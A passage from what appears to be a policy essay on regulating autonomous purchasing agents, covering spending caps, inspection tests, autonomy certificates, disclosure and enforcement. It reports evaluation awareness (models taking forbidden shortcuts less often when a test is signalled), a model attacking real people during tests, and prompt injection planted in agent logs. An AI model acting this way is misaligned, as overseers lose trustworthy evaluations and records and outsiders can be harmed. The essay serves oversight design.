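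Reed and colleagues also expect that regulators will often have to let firms design their own safeguards, because regulators don't know enough about each use to prescribe them. That seems right for runtime learning but too pessimistic for spending caps, since financial regulators already require limits on orders from trading software.

### Which form suits which control

Autonomy limits suit a fixed technical rule because software can enforce them and an inspector can quickly check whether it does. The law should specify how a spending cap works, for example by requiring that it count linked orders together and that the agent be unable to change it. In most cases the firm should choose the amount, since €1,000 a day may be more than a bakery needs but too little for a builder. Legislators should set the amount themselves where outsiders bear the loss, because the firm then has little reason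 to choose a low one.

A fixed rule, such as a ban on agents changing their own permissions, can cover only a small part of runtime learning. The rest needs a process duty tied to a result. For example, a firm could be required to compare an agent's current behaviour regularly with its behaviour at release, and to act if out-of-scope actions have doubled. If only the comparison were required, the firm could run it every three months and ignore what it found.

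Fixed rules on delegation work well within one firm's systems, where software can check that no sub-agent has more authority than the agent that started it. When another company's agent is involved, the law has to rely more on liability. The firm usually can't inspect that company's software, but it can choose whom to deal with, and it can sue if something goes wrong.

Tool access needs a mixture of forms: a fixed rule on narrow permissions, guidance on defensive techniques, and attack tests that measure the outcome.

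Liability should back up all four controls, since no inspector will find everything. It replaces them poorly when victims can't trace the harm to an agent or when the agent's owner can't pay.

### How an inspector could test the controls

To test a spending cap, an inspector should send the forbidden tool call directly to the payment software, bypassing the model, as well as ask the agent to overspend. An agent's refusal shows how the model behaves, but it doesn't show whether the cap works. The inspector could also split a purchase into parts, submit two orders at the same instant, place orders on either side of midnight, or go through a sub-agent. A few attempts of each kind are informative because ordinary software usually gives the same answer every time, but testing a model's behaviour takes far more runs because its answers vary.

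The same approach works for tools and delegation. Besides withdrawing a grant in the middle of a task, the inspector can try to use an expired login or change a supplier's bank details.

The inspector can test human review with a set of planted requests. Suppose reviewers stop 24 of 30 harmful ones. The measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 90%. In one visit, the inspector can therefore detect reviewers who approve nearly everything, but can't determine whether a firm narrowly meets an 80% standard. That requires the firm's own larger tests, and the inspector can use the visit to judge whether those tests were realistic.

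Replaying logs works well for checking software. An inspector can run a year of recorded tool calls through the current permission checks and see whether they would now block the thirty duplicate orders. Replay is less useful for checking the model, which may respond to the same email by choosing a different supplier and requesting a quote that isn't in the logs. Repeated runs show how often the agent would now make a given choice, but not why it made that choice in March.

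Replay also requires a log that has not been falsified. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts and outputs as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display them as critical to security. This applies to inspectors too, because an agent's output could contain a prompt injection aimed at any AI system they use to read millions of log entries.

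Live trials can reveal problems that a test copy lacks, such as a forgotten login or a supplier that ignores grants. A firm might first have the agent propose orders for a buyer to place, then let it spend €200 a day for a month. But live trials can hurt outsiders, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It was then able to resume most of its evaluations. A trial of the purchasing agent would need simpler precautions of this kind, including a small budget, suppliers who have agreed to take part, and a person watching who can stop it.

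### When the agent suspects a test

Tests of a model's behaviour are much less useful if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

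The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, which may not have changed what it did. Anthropic has a narrower measure that examines the model's internal workings for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

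An inspector needs that estimate, but the available evidence conflicts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The comparison used only one test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

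In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective changed its success rate, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

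A test can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is, and an inspector can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin. If an agent behaved like Fable 5.2 in the shortcut test, an announced inspection would understate its shortcuts almost fivefold. It would help to run each task with and without signs of a test, report the difference, and compare both results with logs from ordinary use.

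Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model that had attacked real people during AISI's tests. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a failed inspection on the grounds that its agent guessed the supplier was fake.

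Whether a model detects that it is being tested matters least for controls outside the model. A working payment cap blocks a €1,200 order that exceeds the limit either way.

### Autonomy certificates

Few regulators could run all these tests themselves, so they might rely on independent certifiers, as the AI AGENT Act would. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, proposes a certificate specifying the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

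To get an autonomy certificate, a developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certifier would issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies, nonprofits such as METR, or companies could do the certifying.

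A supplier might accept large orders only from agents certified at Level 4 or below, which can ask a person to approve important purchases. But the certificate would cover how much the agent involves people, not how much it can spend, so the supplier would still need proof of its spending authority. A provider with 5,000 customers can't have each customer's setup certified separately, so the certificate would have to cover a range of settings, and each deployer would be responsible for staying within it. A certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should retest a sample of certified agents.

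Because such a certificate can lapse when the agent or its environment changes, Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker renewal for minor updates. A full retest after every change would be wasteful, because most changes affect only some of the controls:

| Change | What to retest | What usually needs only a quick check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Attack tests, out-of-scope actions, behaviour with existing notes | Payment caps and withdrawal of grants |
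| New scaffold version | Caps, permissions, logs, and whether instructions survive shortening | Reviewers' catch rate, if the approval screen is the same |
| New tool or wider permission | Access limits, risky combinations of tools, attacks through the new tool | Controls on unrelated tools |
| New approval screen or heavier workload | Planted requests | Attack tests on the model |
| New purpose or setting | Risk assessment, autonomy level, human oversight | Software that hasn't changed |

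Providers should be able to release an urgent security fix first and finish the retest within, say, seven days. Otherwise the retesting rule would leave a known weakness open to attackers.

### What developers disclose

Buyers can rarely find out what testing an agent has had. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of 30 agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. They found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents and no disclosed internal safety results for 25. Documentation for half the agents referred to an AI safety framework, while ten had no documentation of one. Nine had published scores on capability tests, but only four had a published safety report on the agent itself, as distinct from its model.

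Business platforms, the group closest to the purchasing agent, disclosed the least. They had no public information for 66% of the safety items in the index, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, for example, said an outside company had tested its agents' security but did not publish the method or results.

These figures cover only public information up to 31 December 2025, so they may leave out tests that companies ran but didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries and received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Some developers have since released detailed results for newer models, including Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2. But results for a model don't show how it behaves in an agent that another company builds around it.

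Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. A modest requirement would be for providers to complete a standard form stating who tested the agent, which version they tested and what they found. This would be little extra work for providers that already test their agents, and it would reveal which providers don't.

### Certainty, cost and duplication

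The main argument for specific rules is that firms know what to do before anyone is harmed. Reed and colleagues report that firms are reluctant to build safeguards when they don't know whether the safeguards will work or satisfy the regulator. If a rule requires a firm to block the fourth identical order, the firm can program the block this week, but it may not learn what "reasonable care" means until a court decides a case. Liability also does little for a job applicant who never learns that an agent rejected her, because she doesn't know she might have a claim.

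Opponents reply that specific rules burden small firms, go out of date quickly and duplicate existing law. If testing and paperwork cost $20,000 a year regardless of a firm's size, a firm with 500 agents pays $40 per agent, while a bakery with one agent pays the full $20,000, probably more than the agent saves it. Reed and colleagues note that an EU bank using AI for credit scoring must already comply with data protection, AI, investment, consumer credit and equality law, and has to answer incompatible questions about the same system under them.

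The cost to small firms is a good reason to put testing duties on providers. If a provider spends $200,000 testing a product for 5,000 customers, that comes to $40 each. A bakery that buys the product would then only have to stay within the tested settings. This doesn't help a firm that builds its own agent, though that firm has chosen to take on more responsibility than the bakery.

The objection that rules become outdated is convincing for named techniques and exact figures, but much less so for a rule that an agent may not raise its own spending limit. Legislators can put the figures in secondary rules that expire after three years unless the regulator renews them. Duplication matters most when the firm bears the loss, as with the unwanted chairs, because contract law already gives it a reason to act. Where several regulators are involved, they could all accept the same test report. These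 points apply whether or not agents get their own legal category.

### Regulators' staff and skills

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments currently struggle to provide the deep technical expertise and costly investment needed to govern agents. They also warn that the EU's split of enforcement between national authorities and its AI Office could delay action on agents.

Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors who work in pairs, and each inspection takes a week. Working 45 weeks a year, they can do 450 inspections annually. If 50,000 firms use covered agents, each can expect a visit about once every 111 years. If a firm saves $10,000 a year by skipping a control, and only these visits would reveal it, the fine would have to exceed about $1.1 million for compliance to be cheaper. The same inspectors could instead visit each of 200 providers twice a year and have 50 visits left for firms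 named in complaints or incident reports.

Reed and colleagues suspect that only the staff of major AI providers have the expertise to analyse risks across a whole sector, and suggest that regulators might require those companies to do it. This is practical, but the companies would be looking for faults in their own products. A regulator would still need a few people skilled enough to notice a bad analysis, and would have to compete with the same companies to hire them.

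A regulator with a small team also has to choose which kinds of oversight to do itself. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. A regulator could leave most audits to certifiers and most monitoring to firms, and keep its own experts for investigations, because firms have the most to hide after an incident.

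### Agents from abroad and agents on open models

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, as well as AI systems whose output people use there. But it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU. Reed and colleagues add that a supplier's home government may object to foreign regulation. The UK's guidance on critical third parties proposes cooperation with the regulator in the supplier's home country, which works best if that country has similar rules. If every country extends its own rules to the same provider, some of those rules will conflict.

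A country can usually regulate local companies more easily than foreign ones. A regulator could forbid local firms to use a covered agent unless its provider supplies the required test results. A foreign provider would then have a commercial reason to supply them, whatever its own government thinks.

That doesn't work for an individual who downloads an open model and runs an agent at home. There may be no provider to inspect, and the user can remove any limit in the scaffold. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have a publicly available scaffold that anyone can modify. Few hobbyists would obey a duty to test for drift every three months, and enforcing it would mean inspecting home computers, which would be disproportionate for an agent that orders groceries.

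Controls are more realistic at the services the agent uses. A bank can cap payments from an account, a shop can reject repeated orders, and a website can limit how many requests it accepts. These controls also work on foreign agents, but some require the service to recognise an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable details that let websites verify them, while six explicitly presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser agent didn't identify itself.

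A shop could accept small orders from unidentified software and require a person to confirm larger ones. A fraudster with a home-built agent may still get past that check by posing as the person. In that case, a rule about agents adds little to the law against fraud, and the shop's security matters more.
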